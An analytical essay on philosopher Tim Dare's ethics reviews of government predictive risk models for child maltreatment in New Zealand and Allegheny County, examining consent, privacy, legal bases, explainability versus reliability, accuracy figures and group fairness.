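# Tim Dare on transparency, consent and public accountability in government algorithms

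## Tim Dare and the government tools he has reviewed

Tim Dare is a philosopher at the University of Auckland, trained in law, who advises New Zealand government agencies on the ethics of using people's data. Much of his advice concerns predictive risk models, statistical tools that use past records to estimate how likely a person is to experience an event such as abuse in early childhood. The tools use administrative data, which are the benefit, birth and child protection records that agencies collect while running services. Because people gave that information for other purposes, such as getting a payment or registering a birth, an agency that wants to use it to score them has to decide whether it may do so without consent, what it must explain, and who outside the project should have a say or check the results. Dare worked out many of his answers while reviewing two child protection tools,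 one in New Zealand and one in Pennsylvania.

### From law to data ethics

In the University of Auckland profile *Helping government agencies treat people ethically*, Dare recalls leaving school at 14 to work on shearing gangs, in a grocery store and, for a while, building coffins. He went back to school as an adult and took a joint degree in law and philosophy. According to the biography in RNZ's *A panel discussion on gene editing, ethics, and whether you should do* (2018), he then worked briefly as a lawyer, earned a doctorate in the philosophy of law and began his academic career in the early 1990s. He has written on lawyers' duties to their clients, on immunisation programmes and on parents' rights over their children's medical treatment.

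Dare's work on predictive tools began in 2012, when he was asked to assess a model for predicting child maltreatment. The Ministry of Social Development, which runs New Zealand's benefit system, had commissioned the economist Rhema Vaithianathan and a team of researchers to find out whether administrative data could identify children at risk, and they produced the Vulnerable Children model. In *Vulnerable Children*, Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2012) called for a full ethical evaluation before the model was used. Dare (2013) provided that evaluation in September 2013, in *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*.

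The 2012 report lists Dare as the team's member for ethics, so he was reviewing work by a group he had belonged to. Vaithianathan also led the team that built the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Dare and Eileen Gambrill, a social welfare scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed that tool in *Ethical Analysis* (2017) for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county published the review in 2017, but they had finished it before staff began using the tool in August 2016. The county calls their analysis independent. These connections don't make the arguments in either review better or worse, but they do affect how much weight an agency should put on the fact that a review took place.

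By 2018 the ministry employed Dare to give data ethics advice. At first he assessed individual proposals to use client information, and later he helped design a standard process for assessing them, the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics framework. He has also worked for the Ministry of Education, which in 2023 replaced its ten neighbourhood-based funding bands for schools with an Equity Index. The index uses 37 variables about pupils to estimate how disadvantaged each school's pupils are. Dare reviewed it as the ministry's ethics adviser and described it in *Navigating ethical dilemma in education data*, a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation post that data.govt.nz lists under May 2025. His byline there lists him as a professor of philosophy at Auckland and ethics adviser to both ministries. The academic directory PhilPeople lists him as part-time.

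The Marsden Fund, which supports basic research in New Zealand, awarded Dare NZ$635,000 for a project on the ethics of predictive analytics, according to Scoop's *University of Auckland Celebrates $19.8M from Marsden Fund*. The project ran from 2018 to 2020, with Vaithianathan as associate investigator. Her research centre, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, promised practical guidelines for the ethical use of these tools in social policy on its project page, *An Ethical Framework for Social Policy Applications of Predictive Analytics*. No guidelines appear on that page or in the centre's *Our publications*, where the newest entry dates from May 2021. Dare's PhilPeople profile, which is incomplete, lists nothing identifiable from the project either. The team may have finished the guidelines without listing them in any of these places.

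### How the two tools work

The Vulnerable Children model estimated the chance that a child would have a maltreatment finding by age five. A finding meant that a social worker had gathered and recorded clear and sufficient evidence of neglect or of emotional, physical or sexual abuse. Unreported or unsubstantiated maltreatment did not count, so the model predicted what the child protection system would find rather than all the maltreatment that would occur.

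To build it, the ministry linked benefit records with records from Child, Youth and Family, which was then the national child protection agency. It removed identifying details and gave the researchers an 80% sample. They studied 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families had started a period on a main benefit before the child turned two. About a third of all children born in those years had contact with the benefit system by age two.

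The model scored each period on a benefit, which the researchers called a spell. A new spell began when a child entered or re-entered the benefit system, or when the type of benefit or the child's caregivers changed. A child's score could change from one spell to the next, and Vaithianathan and colleagues give the example of a low score that might rise sharply when a caregiver has a new partner with a history of neglect. Most children had only one spell before age two, and about 60% had started their first by the time they were born. A typical first score would have relied mostly on records about the adults and any older children, since the baby had hardly any record yet.

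The team used the linked data to construct 224 variables that might help with prediction. These covered the child's own contact with child protection, the histories of other children in the family, whether there were one or two caregivers, their ages and qualifications, and whether they had come to the attention of child protection before age 16. The researchers then split the sample at random, using 70% to build the model and 30% to test it.

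On the larger part they ran a probit regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Each variable *x* gets a weight *b*, and the model adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability:

P(finding by age five) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The software worked through the candidate variables in steps, dropping those that made no statistically significant contribution (the cut-off was a p-value of 0.02) or that exactly duplicated another variable, which left 132. The researchers then scored the 30% of children they had held back and compared the scores with what had happened to those children. This is a fairer test than scoring the children used to build the model, because a model can fit the quirks of the data that produced it.

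The weights do not identify causes. Vaithianathan and colleagues say they looked for the variables that best separated high-risk spells from low-risk ones, and a slightly different selection procedure might have kept different variables. This limits what anyone could usefully tell a family about the reasons for its score.

Finally, the researchers ranked the spells by probability and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles, with decile 10 the riskiest. Nearly half of the children whose first spell fell in decile 10 had a finding by age five. The computer could automatically send scores to front-line staff, an outside provider or a central agency. The 2012 report gave the example of offering intensive home visiting to families in the top two deciles, which contained a fifth of the spells but only about 5% of all New Zealand children in the cohort. Dare supported this kind of targeted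 help, but he thought a fixed decile cut-off might be arbitrary.

The Allegheny tool scores calls to the county's hotline for suspected child abuse or neglect. Its developers considered scoring every child at birth but decided against it. When a call comes in, staff look up the people named in it, and the system links the county's records about them, including health, court and earlier welfare records. The tool scores every child in the referral, including those the caller did not name as victims, and shows the highest score, typically within a few hours. Call screeners use this score alongside their own judgement to decide whether to investigate. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes the predicted outcome as a later foster care placement. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening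 Tool*, describes it as the likelihood of harm within two years. These outcomes differ because a placement is also a decision that officials make.

### Weighing and comparing

Dare argues in the same two ways about both tools. He sets out the first in the 2013 review, where he lists the moral considerations that bear on child protection: the rights of children, the rights of parents and other adults, the good and bad consequences of acting, the duties of social workers, and the wider community's interest in fair and efficient institutions. He declines to rank them. Many philosophers give rights what he calls lexical priority, meaning that a right outweighs any competing consideration of another kind, however weighty. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps. Dare objects that in child protection there are rights on both sides. A parent has a right to privacy and a child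 has a right to protection, and a social worker who needs to know what is going on in a home cannot fully honour both. Putting rights first does not settle which of these rights should prevail. He concludes that a reviewer has to identify all the interests and give each its appropriate weight.

The argument is sound but does not fully support his conclusion. Someone could accept that children's rights and parents' rights need weighing against each other and still hold that both outrank, say, a saving in the child protection budget. Conflict among rights is a stronger reason to balance rights against each other than to balance them against everything else. The method also provides no unit for comparing interests, so two careful reviewers could list the same interests and reach opposite verdicts.

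His second habit is comparison. Agencies were responding to child maltreatment long before predictive models existed, and Dare points out that every approach has missed some children, intruded on families who would never have harmed their children, and stigmatised some of those families. A fair assessment of a tool therefore compares its benefits and drawbacks with those of the plausible alternatives. Dare and Gambrill make this point more bluntly about Allegheny, where staff were already deciding which calls to investigate and would go on doing so with or without a score.

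Comparison with social workers suits the Allegheny tool better than the Vulnerable Children model, because someone must decide what to do once a call has come in. The New Zealand model would have scored children whom nobody had reported. For many of their families, the alternative was no individual assessment, only the routine health checks open to every child and whatever a nurse happened to notice. Dare argues that these checks are too light to prevent much maltreatment, since the problem persisted even though they were available to everyone, and that intensive visits to every household would waste money and burden many families needlessly. This is a good case for directing intensive services to the families who need them most, but neither it nor the error rates of social workers can settle whether the state should find those families by scoring everyone who comes onto a benefit.

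Both reviews also rely on information from the developers, which limits how reliable their comparisons between the tools and current practice can be. Dare says in 2013 that he has assumed the claims about the model's predictive power are accurate, and the Allegheny review comments on two papers by the team that built the tool.

### The two verdicts

In 2013 Dare concluded that predictive risk modelling for child maltreatment was ethically justified, provided that the ministry addressed his 17 recommendations. He thought many of the ethical problems could be reduced, and that the potential benefits might plausibly outweigh the rest. These are the recommendations that bear on data use, openness and oversight:

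- Expand the databases to include as many New Zealand children as possible (2).
- Share the model's output as narrowly as possible, only with senior and carefully trained staff, and consider how much detail they need (6 and 7).
- Find ways of engaging with the media that promote an accurate account of the model and minimise stigma (10).
- Monitor and minimise invasions of privacy that could appear discriminatory (14).
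- Place staff who see the information under a specific duty of confidentiality (15).
- Do not treat the model as a replacement for the judgement of experienced professionals (16).
- Decide which staff or services will monitor the model and engage with families (17).

Most of the 17 recommendations are about keeping information inside the system. Only the one on the media deals with telling outsiders anything. None would require the ministry to tell a family that it had a score, ask before using its records, or have an outside body check the results. Recommendation 11 says families should be free to refuse services, but by then the model has already used their data. The call for wider databases looks odd in a list so concerned with privacy. Part of the reason for it is that a model limited to benefit recipients places all its burdens on a group that already faces considerable discrimination.

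The 2017 verdict was also conditional. The reviewers found that using the Allegheny tool was ethically appropriate, subject to their recommendations. They asked for protocols on information about people who are not the main concern of a call, for access to scores to be limited to trained staff who need them, and for the county to commit to monitoring the tool, the training and the services that follow. But they went further than Dare had in 2013, seeing significant ethical issues in *not* using the most accurate measure available and writing that it was "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using it. This is hard to reconcile with the balancing method, which treats accuracy as one good among several, because a slightly more accurate tool might need far more intrusive records. Dare was more guarded in his 2025 post on the Equity Index, writing that ministries are "arguably" obliged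 to use such tools when they can, and that they must have systems to manage the risks.

Dare generally expects ethics reviews to give conditional approval. He told the RNZ panel in 2018 that, after years on ethics committees, he struggled to remember one flatly refusing a proposal; committees usually ask for added protections or a better consent process. On that view, a review has its effect mainly through its conditions, which are easily left out when the approval is reported. Allegheny County now tells the public that the reviewers found its tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches, but omits the words "subject to the recommendations".

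## Deciding whether personal data may be used without consent

The Vulnerable Children model would have used records that families had supplied for other reasons to score them. In his 2013 review, Dare acknowledged that this would happen without their consent or even their knowledge. He considered whether parents had consented in the paperwork they signed, and decided the ministry could not safely rely on it. He still thought the ministry could justify using the records because of what was at stake for children.

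### Privacy and confidentiality

Dare distinguishes confidentiality from privacy, though people often call both "privacy". In his usage, confidentiality concerns the disclosure of information, and a doctor breaches it by passing on a patient's health records without permission. Privacy protects private life from intrusion, whether or not the intruder learns or repeats anything. Someone who peers into a bedroom invades the occupant's privacy even if they never mention what they saw.

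The distinction matters because the usual safeguards mostly protect confidentiality. A ministry could show a risk score to only three senior staff and bind them to secrecy, and the family might still object that nobody had the right to calculate it. Dare accepts this and adds that families who are scored might reasonably feel that the state had given their privacy less weight than other people's.

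His answer draws on feminist criticism of privacy. The idea that family life was none of the state's business had left women exposed to abuse at home, and some feminists wanted to give up the right to privacy altogether. Dare does not go that far, but he argues that harm to vulnerable people is a public concern, which can justify monitoring a household, or even interfering in it, when necessary to protect them.

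This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the home is simply off limits, but it deals with only one side of the feminist worry. The philosopher Judith DeCew, whom Dare quotes here, says the state has to take domestic abuse seriously and also stay out of the most intimate parts of women's lives. A system that compiles the family histories of mothers on benefits adds to the worry about intrusion, even if it helps with abuse.

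Dare concludes that the safeguards he proposes elsewhere can meet the privacy concerns. But most of them limit who sees the scores or make the resulting services less burdensome, and he had already said that such measures do not remedy an intrusion. Only his recommendation on discriminatory invasions of privacy deals with intrusion directly. His argument works better as a claim that protecting children outweighs the intrusion than that safeguards remove it.

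### Three grounds for confidentiality

Dare sets out three defences of confidentiality and argues that all of them allow exceptions. One appeals to autonomy. If a woman tells an agency about her health or home life on the understanding that it will use the information only for certain purposes, respecting her choice means keeping to those purposes. The limits on the agency therefore depend on what she agreed to, and her right may also conflict with someone else's.

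Another defence of confidentiality appeals to its good consequences. Patients and clients speak more frankly to doctors and lawyers who keep secrets, and they get better help as a result. On this view, a professional may disclose a secret when silence would do more harm. Dare's examples include the code of the Australian and New Zealand Association of Social Workers, which allowed disclosure where keeping quiet might endanger a child. He also describes a mixed view, on which professionals should treat confidentiality as a more or less absolute duty because everyone benefits when they do. He thinks the professional codes show that such duties have exceptions, and that in hard cases nobody can apply them without weighing confidentiality against the public good.

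A referee of the review thought this comparison with emergencies was a little forced, since the model promised gains in child health and not the avoidance of an emergency. Dare replied in a footnote that a credible risk to an identifiable child might be reason enough to override confidentiality. But a doctor who breaks a confidence already knows who is in danger, whereas the model has to process every family's records before it can flag any child. The exception to confidentiality might justify telling a social worker about a flagged child, but it is much harder to use it to justify processing all the other families' records.

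The argument from good consequences also gives an agency a reason for caution, because parents who hear that benefit applications are used to calculate a maltreatment score may leave out information or delay applying.

### The benefit application form

If respect for autonomy depends on what people agreed to, the forms they signed matter. On its standard benefit forms, the ministry told applicants that it was collecting information for purposes including the "care and protection needs of children" and support and services for their families. The same wording appears in *Special Needs Grant*, a 2010 application form from Work and Income, the ministry's benefit service, in a list of seven purposes that also includes research and advice to government. Dare first considers the natural reading, that a parent who signed had agreed to the ministry using the information to protect children, so using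 it in a model with that aim would respect the parent's choice.

He then raises the worry that applicants have little real choice, since they need the money and cannot negotiate the terms. He replies that it would be paternalistic to disregard a choice that people made after reading the terms, and that most of us have fewer options than we would like but our choices are still our own. He dismisses the worry too quickly. Someone who takes a dull job because there are no better ones nearby also has few options, but here the agency that controls the benefit writes the conditions. The *Special Needs Grant* form warned that the ministry might decline an application if the applicant withheld information. We can refuse to treat a signature on such a form as free consent without insulting the applicant's judgement, because the applicant may have judged correctly that signing was the only way to get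 paid.

The second difficulty is whether applicants understood what they were signing. Informed consent is agreement given freely by someone who knows what their information will be used for and what may follow. The referee suggested asking whether applicants understood that the ministry could use their information to classify them as being at high risk of child maltreatment, and doubted that they did. Dare agreed that they probably did not, but he thought informed consent required more: a description of the tool, a warning to applicants that it might put them in the high-risk group, and an explanation of what would happen to them if it did.

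Oddly, he was less sure that the answer to this fuller question was no. He suggested that families might have consented on the understanding that few people would see the scores and that any services would be optional, supportive and non-punitive. But people who did not know that a score was possible cannot have agreed to one on particular terms, so his suggestion makes sense only as a guess about what families would have said if someone had told them.

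The wording of the 2010 form is another reason not to treat a signature on it as consent. The ministry explained that it was listing the purposes because the Privacy Act required it to tell applicants about them, and applicants signed to confirm that they were aware of the privacy information and understood it. The ministry did not ask whether they agreed to each use. The privacy statement was therefore a notice, and signing it showed at most that an applicant had read it.

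The model was also likely to draw on birth records, which makes the problem harder. New Zealand parents must register a birth, so registration is not evidence that they accepted any conditions about data. Dare also notes that the clauses on the benefit forms are so broad that they might permit far wider sharing than he thinks right. He tentatively concludes that an agency should not place much weight on these clauses.

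The remaining argument is that the rights of vulnerable children may take priority over their families' confidentiality, particularly if the agency tightly restricts how it uses the information. An agency that relies on this argument has to admit that it is overriding the families' interest in confidentiality and show that the benefit to children is large enough to justify this. It should not tell ministers or the public that the families consented.

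Emily Keddell, a social work scholar at the University of Otago, pressed this point in *The ethics of predictive risk modelling in the Aotearoa/New Zealand child welfare context* (2015). She objected to the use of information without consent, the breaches of privacy and the stigma, and argued that there was no clear evidence of benefits that outweighed them. Dare could reply that he had conceded the lack of consent, and that narrow disclosure and voluntary services reduce the harms she lists. He has a weaker reply to her point about evidence, because his argument depends on the benefits outweighing the harms, and accurately predicting maltreatment helps a child only if the services that follow work. Dare himself listed the efficacy of those services among his concerns.

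### How much staff should see

Since the families have not agreed, Dare wants staff to learn as little about them as possible. He describes three versions of what senior social workers might receive from the model:

- full details of a family's circumstances, with its risk ranking and any changes that had altered it;
- a list of names with risk scores;
- only the names of the families at highest risk.

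Dare prefers the narrowest version that still protects children. He thinks the agency's managers must show that staff could not provide effective services without the extra information before letting them see more.

Social workers would therefore start with the list of names and assess each family on it much as they would any other. If the ministry offered the same home visits to every family in the top two deciles, staff would not need the scores. In decile 10, 48% of children had a finding by age five, compared with 29% in decile 9. If the ministry kept the most intensive visits for decile 10, staff would need to know which decile a family was in. A simple marker would be enough for that, and the ministry would still have to justify giving them anything more.

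However, anyone who knows what a bare list is for can tell that every family on it has a high score. The list also leaves social workers to learn about the families by visiting and asking questions, which protects the families' confidentiality but somewhat reduces their privacy. The test covers only what staff see, so the computer would still process the linked records of every family it scored, including the many whose names never reached a social worker. Dare's recommendation to expand the databases would increase the number of such families. An agency could reasonably extend his burden of proof to the inputs by asking how much accuracy the model would lose without each database.

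### Scoring after a call

By 2017 Dare was more pessimistic about consent. In their review of the Allegheny tool, he and Gambrill wrote that effective informed consent procedures for predictive models are difficult and perhaps impossible to design. Agencies combine data from many sources and reuse it for new purposes, and people often had no choice about supplying it. The reviewers thought the lack of consent was easier to justify because the county scored families only after a call to its hotline, instead of at birth.

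They gave three reasons. A call, unlike the birth of a child, provides at least some grounds for looking further into a particular case. Scoring after a call also means opening the records of fewer families. Finally, if the county was already entitled to look at these records when a call came in, the tool let it do so more effectively. Dare and Gambrill say that the strength of this last reason depends on how far the tool provides information that would have been available, in principle, to "a diligent call screener".

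A diligent screener could have looked up the records, but none of them contains the score. No screener could work it out in their head during a shift, because they would have to weigh a large number of facts about several people against the outcomes of thousands of earlier cases. So the argument supports the county's access to the records better than it supports the new prediction. The tool also changes access in practice, even if screeners could already see the records "in principle". Before the tool, a busy screener might never have opened the file of an uncle who lived in the house, which gave people on the edge of a case some protection. The tool can pull in such files every time. Dare and Gambrill recognise that access used to be more haphazard and ask for protocols on information about these people, but they assume that the tool gives the county no new rights of access. A reviewer should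 have the agency's lawyers confirm that assumption before relying on it.

Their first reason casts doubt on Dare's earlier verdict. If the county would have had no independent grounds for overriding consent when a child was born, it is hard to see what grounds the New Zealand ministry had when a parent applied for a benefit, since nobody had reported those families either. Dare could say, as he did in 2013, that the general interest in preventing maltreatment was enough, but then the phone call matters less than the 2017 review suggests.

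### Hello Baby and the choice to opt out

Allegheny County later built a model that does score families around a birth. Hello Baby uses county records to decide which new parents to offer extra support. In *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*, which used the project's provisional name, Veale (2019) makes the case for acting before anyone refers a family: about 65% of the children who died in the county, most of them babies and toddlers, had never been referred to the human services department.

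In the *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020), officials at the county's Department of Human Services described how parents could opt out of the model. Hospital staff would give parents a handout explaining the programme and how to opt out, and the county would then post them the same information. Parents who missed the chance to opt out before the county scored them could still refuse the services, and those who did opt out could get the services in other ways. Officials also promised that opting out or refusing would not affect a family's child welfare case. These provisions go well beyond Dare's 2013 recommendations, which gave families no way to avoid the scoring.

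The county called the arrangement "passive consent". Deborah Daro of Chapin Hall, a research centre at the University of Chicago, objected that passive consent is appropriate only when the risk is minimal and written agreement is impractical. She asked whether an institutional review board, a committee that approves research on people, had accepted it, and if not, why the county was not asking parents to opt in. Officials replied that running the model "commits clients to nothing" and that the county had no such board. They overlooked the distinction Dare drew in 2013. A family that never hears from a service may still mind that the county went through its records. An opt-out is worth having because it lets parents who object refuse, but it does not show that the others agreed, since they have just had a baby and may not have read the handout.

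The county had also asked Michael Veale of University College London to review the plan. His recommendations on data minimisation (keeping only the information a purpose requires) extend Dare's narrowest-disclosure test. The model gave scores up to 20, and a family needed at least 15 to qualify for targeted services. Veale proposed replacing lower scores with the word "Ineligible", deleting scores once nobody needed them, and making any remaining scores as coarse as possible. He allowed an exception for research, provided the county kept those scores separately.

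The county adopted part of this. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, service providers would receive a referral without a score, and the case management system would hold nothing about families below the threshold. But a data warehouse for analysts would permanently keep the scores of everyone the county had assessed. Deleting the scores would have offered limited protection because, as Veale pointed out, anyone with a copy of the model and a family's records could easily recalculate them. He therefore wanted a public, binding pledge, enforceable by outsiders, about what the county could use the system for. Officials promised never to use the scores in child welfare investigations, but referred the idea of a binding pledge to a local task force on algorithms.

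### New Zealand law since 2013

In his 2013 review, Dare left legal assessment to others, but he did cite the Privacy Commissioner's power under the Privacy Act 1993 to authorise uses of personal information that would otherwise break the rules. The Commissioner could do so if the public interest substantially outweighed the interference with privacy. Dare took this as a sign that privacy rights can be overridden, but warned that nobody could assume the Commissioner would approve the model.

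The power is now in section 30 of the Privacy Act 2020, but it would be a poor basis for routine scoring, such as a model that runs whenever someone starts a benefit. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Section 30 authorisations*, the power is mainly for one-off situations, and the Commissioner may not authorise the use of a person's information if that person has objected. The page lists no current authorisations.

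Ordinarily, under principle 10 of New Zealand's *Privacy Act 2020*, an agency that obtained personal information for one purpose may use it for another only if it reasonably believes that an exception applies. The exceptions include a directly related purpose, the person's authorisation, research that does not identify anyone when published, and uses necessary to prevent or lessen a serious threat to someone's life or health. Building a model and running it can therefore fall under different rules. Researchers who test a model on anonymous records have a fairly clear exception, but an official who scores a named family needs a different exception or another law.

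One such law is the Oranga Tamariki Act. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) explains that section 66C lets agencies tell each other what they know about a child for certain purposes to do with the child's wellbeing or safety, which cover early support as well as reports of danger. For some of these purposes, agencies may use information they already hold regardless of why they collected it, according to a separate guide from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Oranga Tamariki, the agency that replaced Child, Youth and Family, tells staff that children's wellbeing and best interests take precedence over a duty of confidentiality when sharing information under the Act. This is close to the priority Dare argued for. Staff must also consult the child or a representative where appropriate and practicable. An ethics review cannot settle whether the Act permits scoring every child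 in the benefit system before anyone has raised a concern, which is a question for an agency's lawyers.

The law has changed more on telling people about the use of their data than on getting their consent. Since 1 May 2026, principle 3A has required an agency that collects personal information from someone other than the person concerned to take reasonable steps to tell that person what it has collected, why, and who will receive it. There are exceptions, such as when telling people would defeat the purpose of the collection. The principle also does not apply to information that agencies collected before that date, so for years it would not cover much of a family's history.

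The ministry's notices have changed too. Work and Income's current web page *Using your information* tells clients that the ministry sometimes uses statistical predictive modelling tools to decide who needs extra support and to match case managers' workloads to them. Another page, *Collecting your information*, discloses that the ministry creates a "risk rating indicator" for young people who are not in work, education or training. The old forms had nothing so specific about prediction. But *Using your information* describes the general tools in a couple of sentences, without explaining what a high score might lead to, so it falls short of what Dare thought informed consent would require. It also does not mention predicting child maltreatment.

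Clients have no more choice than they did in 2013. The ministry tells them in Work and Income's *Our privacy notice* that they may withhold the information it needs for a benefit, "but it means we can't pay you". The line clients sign at the end of the printed version, Work and Income's *How we protect your privacy* (2022), begins with "I understand", which describes what the signature can show more accurately than "I agree" would. But the printed page leaves out predictive models and refers readers to the website for details, so clients who read only what they are signing won't find out that the ministry uses such models.

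## Deciding what must be explained and what must be shown to work

An agency that scores people without asking them still has to decide what to tell them. Many data ethics guidelines say the agency should be able to explain how its tool reached a result. In *Tread carefully with big data ethics* (July 2018), Dare questioned this requirement and suggested that evidence that a tool works may matter more.

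### The thermometer and the scanner

Dare was responding to two new sets of rules. European data protection rules entitled people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dare thought this went some way towards banning systems too complex for anyone to understand. In New Zealand, the Privacy Commissioner and Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, had just issued principles under which agencies should explain their decisions, and the analysis behind them, in simple language.

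Dare gives two reasons for wanting transparency about a tool's inner logic. First, if nobody can see what a system is doing, it may be relying on an improper correlation, and nobody may know how to fix it when its results go wrong. His example is American police records, where drug possession correlates with ethnicity because officers stop and search young black men more often than white men. Second, giving people reasons is part of respecting them as moral agents, and refusing to explain ourselves to someone suggests that we don't think they deserve an explanation.

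But Dare points out that we rely on plenty of tools we can't explain. A GP who takes his temperature with a digital thermometer probably understands it no better than he does, and neither of them needs to if they have evidence that its readings are right. An engineer at least understands the thermometer, while an algorithm may be beyond everyone, but Dare thinks we can rely on tools that nobody understands. MRI scanners depend on quantum mechanics, which the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understands, and Dare argues that we should go on using them if we know their images are accurate. He concludes that perhaps we should insist on evidence of reliability for automated decisions too.

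The thermometer is a better example than the scanner. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means, but they can use it to calculate how a scanner will behave. A technician can also test a scanner on an object whose contents are known. When the images blur, engineers know where to look for the fault, so they have the ability that Dare's first reason for transparency requires.

Dare doesn't dismiss that reason. He still wants agencies to be able to find improper correlations and work out what has gone wrong, but he says it is unclear what level and kind of transparency this requires. This is a large concession, because a ministry choosing a tool needs to know how much it must be able to inspect. Dare (2018) restated his thesis more firmly in the abstract of a December talk, *Big Data, Transparency, and Explainability*. He put two questions ahead of explainability: whether a system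 is reliable, and whether it is ethically better or worse than other ways of doing the same job. He made the same case in the abstract of his October 2020 Gibbons Lecture, which The Big Q published with the recording. Neither abstract settles how much transparency agencies need to find faults.

The essay is compatible with the Allegheny review, published a year earlier, even though Dare and Gambrill praised predictive models there for being "more transparent than alternatives". They meant that evaluators can measure a model's error rates and allow for them, which is hard to do with a call screener's hunches. A model can be transparent in this sense even if nobody can follow its inner logic.

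The ministry could have provided both kinds of openness with the Vulnerable Children model. The model added up 132 variables with fixed weights, so an analyst could have traced any score back to the records behind it. Dare's argument applies better to tools whose workings people cannot understand.

### How accurate the Vulnerable Children model was

The 2013 review contains the sort of evidence Dare later asked for. About 2% of children in the lowest-risk tenth of the test sample had a maltreatment finding by age five, compared with 48% in the highest-risk tenth. By age seven, the figure for the highest-risk tenth had risen to slightly more than half.

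Dare also reports the area under the curve, a common measure of how well a model ranks people. To draw the curve, researchers try every possible cut-off score and calculate two rates for each:

- true positive rate = flagged children with a finding ÷ all children with a finding
- false positive rate = flagged children without a finding ÷ all children without a finding

They plot one rate against the other. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen child with a finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen child without one. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect model 100%. This model scored about 76%. Dare calls that fair, approaching good, and compares it to the accuracy of a mammogram for a woman with no earlier sign of cancer risk.

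The area under the curve doesn't tell an official how many families a service would visit unnecessarily. For that, the useful figures are that 5.4% of all New Zealand children had a finding by age five, and that the top two deciles contained 5% of children and 37% of the findings. For every 100,000 children, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Finding by age five | No finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
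| Flagged | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,400 | 91,600 | 95,000 |
| Total | 5,400 | 94,600 | 100,000 |

About 60% of the flagged children had no finding. Dare gives a "false positive rate" of 63%, and the difference is probably due to rounding, since flagging 5.4% of children, which also rounds to 5%, would give 63%. He is therefore using the term for the share of flagged children who had no finding. Under the definition used to draw the curve, the rate is the share of children with no finding who were flagged, which is 3,000 out of 94,600, or about 3%. An agency could truthfully publish either number, so it needs to say which definition it is using.

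The model did much better than chance. About 83% of the children with findings came from the third of children whose families had started a benefit before the child turned two. A child picked at random from that third had about a 14% chance of a later finding, compared with 40% for a child in the flagged group. The table cannot show whether social workers would have done as well. Dare thought other methods were "no better and quite probably worse", but he relied on research into other tools and settings and doesn't report a test of social workers on the same children.

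The developers also estimated that offering services to the top two deciles would cost $48,000 for each case of maltreatment avoided. That figure roughly follows from their assumptions that each intervention would cost $8,210, that 37% of flagged children would have a maltreatment finding if nobody intervened, and that services would prevent 46% of those cases.

$8,210 ÷ (0.37 × 0.46) ≈ $48,000

The 46% came from an American home visiting programme. If the New Zealand service worked half as well, the cost per case would double, however accurate the model was.

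### What the totals hide

These figures use official findings to determine whether a child was maltreated. Some maltreatment is never substantiated, so some of the 3,000 apparent false alarms may have been correct. A worse problem arises if officials investigate one group more readily than another. The records will then contain more findings for that group, the model will learn the pattern, and testing it against the same records will make it look accurate.

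Dare and Gambrill recognised this danger in Allegheny County, where black children were almost three times as likely as white children to have some contact with the child welfare system. They said the gap might reflect differences in need, but could also reflect bias. This worried them less than it would have in policing, because a high score would lead to a closer look at the family and an offer of help. That reasoning does nothing for a child whose score is too low, and it only partly reassures a family whose score is too high, because a home visit from child protection can be frightening even when it is meant to help.

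The reviewers also mention a finding that call screeners treated black children more favourably when they had to arrange a visit before deciding whether to investigate. They take this as an example of how predictive models add transparency. But the researchers found it by analysing past human decisions, which the county could have done without a model. The finding therefore supports studying an agency's records more than it supports using them to score people.

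A single accuracy figure can also miss differences between groups. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 children, of whom 100 in A and 50 in B have findings. A tool flags 100 children in A, 40 of them correctly, and 50 in B, 20 of them correctly. In each group, it identifies 40% of the children with findings, and 40% of its flags are correct. But it wrongly flags 60 of the 900 children without findings in A (6.7%) and 30 of the 950 in B (3.2%). A family in A that will never have a finding is therefore about twice as likely to get an unnecessary visit as a similar family in B.

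Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, warn that a tool may be unable to meet every definition of fairness at once, and they ask agencies to consider which definitions suit each use. Leaving ethnicity out of the data doesn't guarantee fairness, because other variables can act as proxies for it. An agency that follows Dare's advice should therefore report the tool's error rates separately for each group.

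### When acting on a prediction changes the result

Anyone who doubts a thermometer can check it against another straight away, but checking a five-year prediction about a baby takes five years, and the agency may act in the meantime. If home visits prevent abuse, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. If the visits lead staff to watch the family more closely, the staff may record a finding that nobody would otherwise have made, which will make the score look more accurate than it was.

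Dare noticed part of this problem in a 2013 footnote. When a family has no finding after a visit, it is hard to know whether the visit helped, and staff may wrongly assume that it did. The original test avoided this difficulty because nobody had used the scores to decide which families to help, but tests run once the model was in use would face it.

In a similar debate in medicine, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that doctors can be justified in trusting an algorithm they cannot inspect if it reliably produces trustworthy results. They would judge its reliability by testing it against known answers and real data, checking whether its results depend on quirks of the model, and considering its track record and experts' judgement of it. They are sceptical of software meant to explain how another program works, because users then need a reason to trust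 the explanation.

But they don't think a doctor can decide what to do from a reliable prediction alone. An algorithm might correctly identify a premature baby as having a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe. A social worker with a reliable risk score faces a similar choice about whether to visit.

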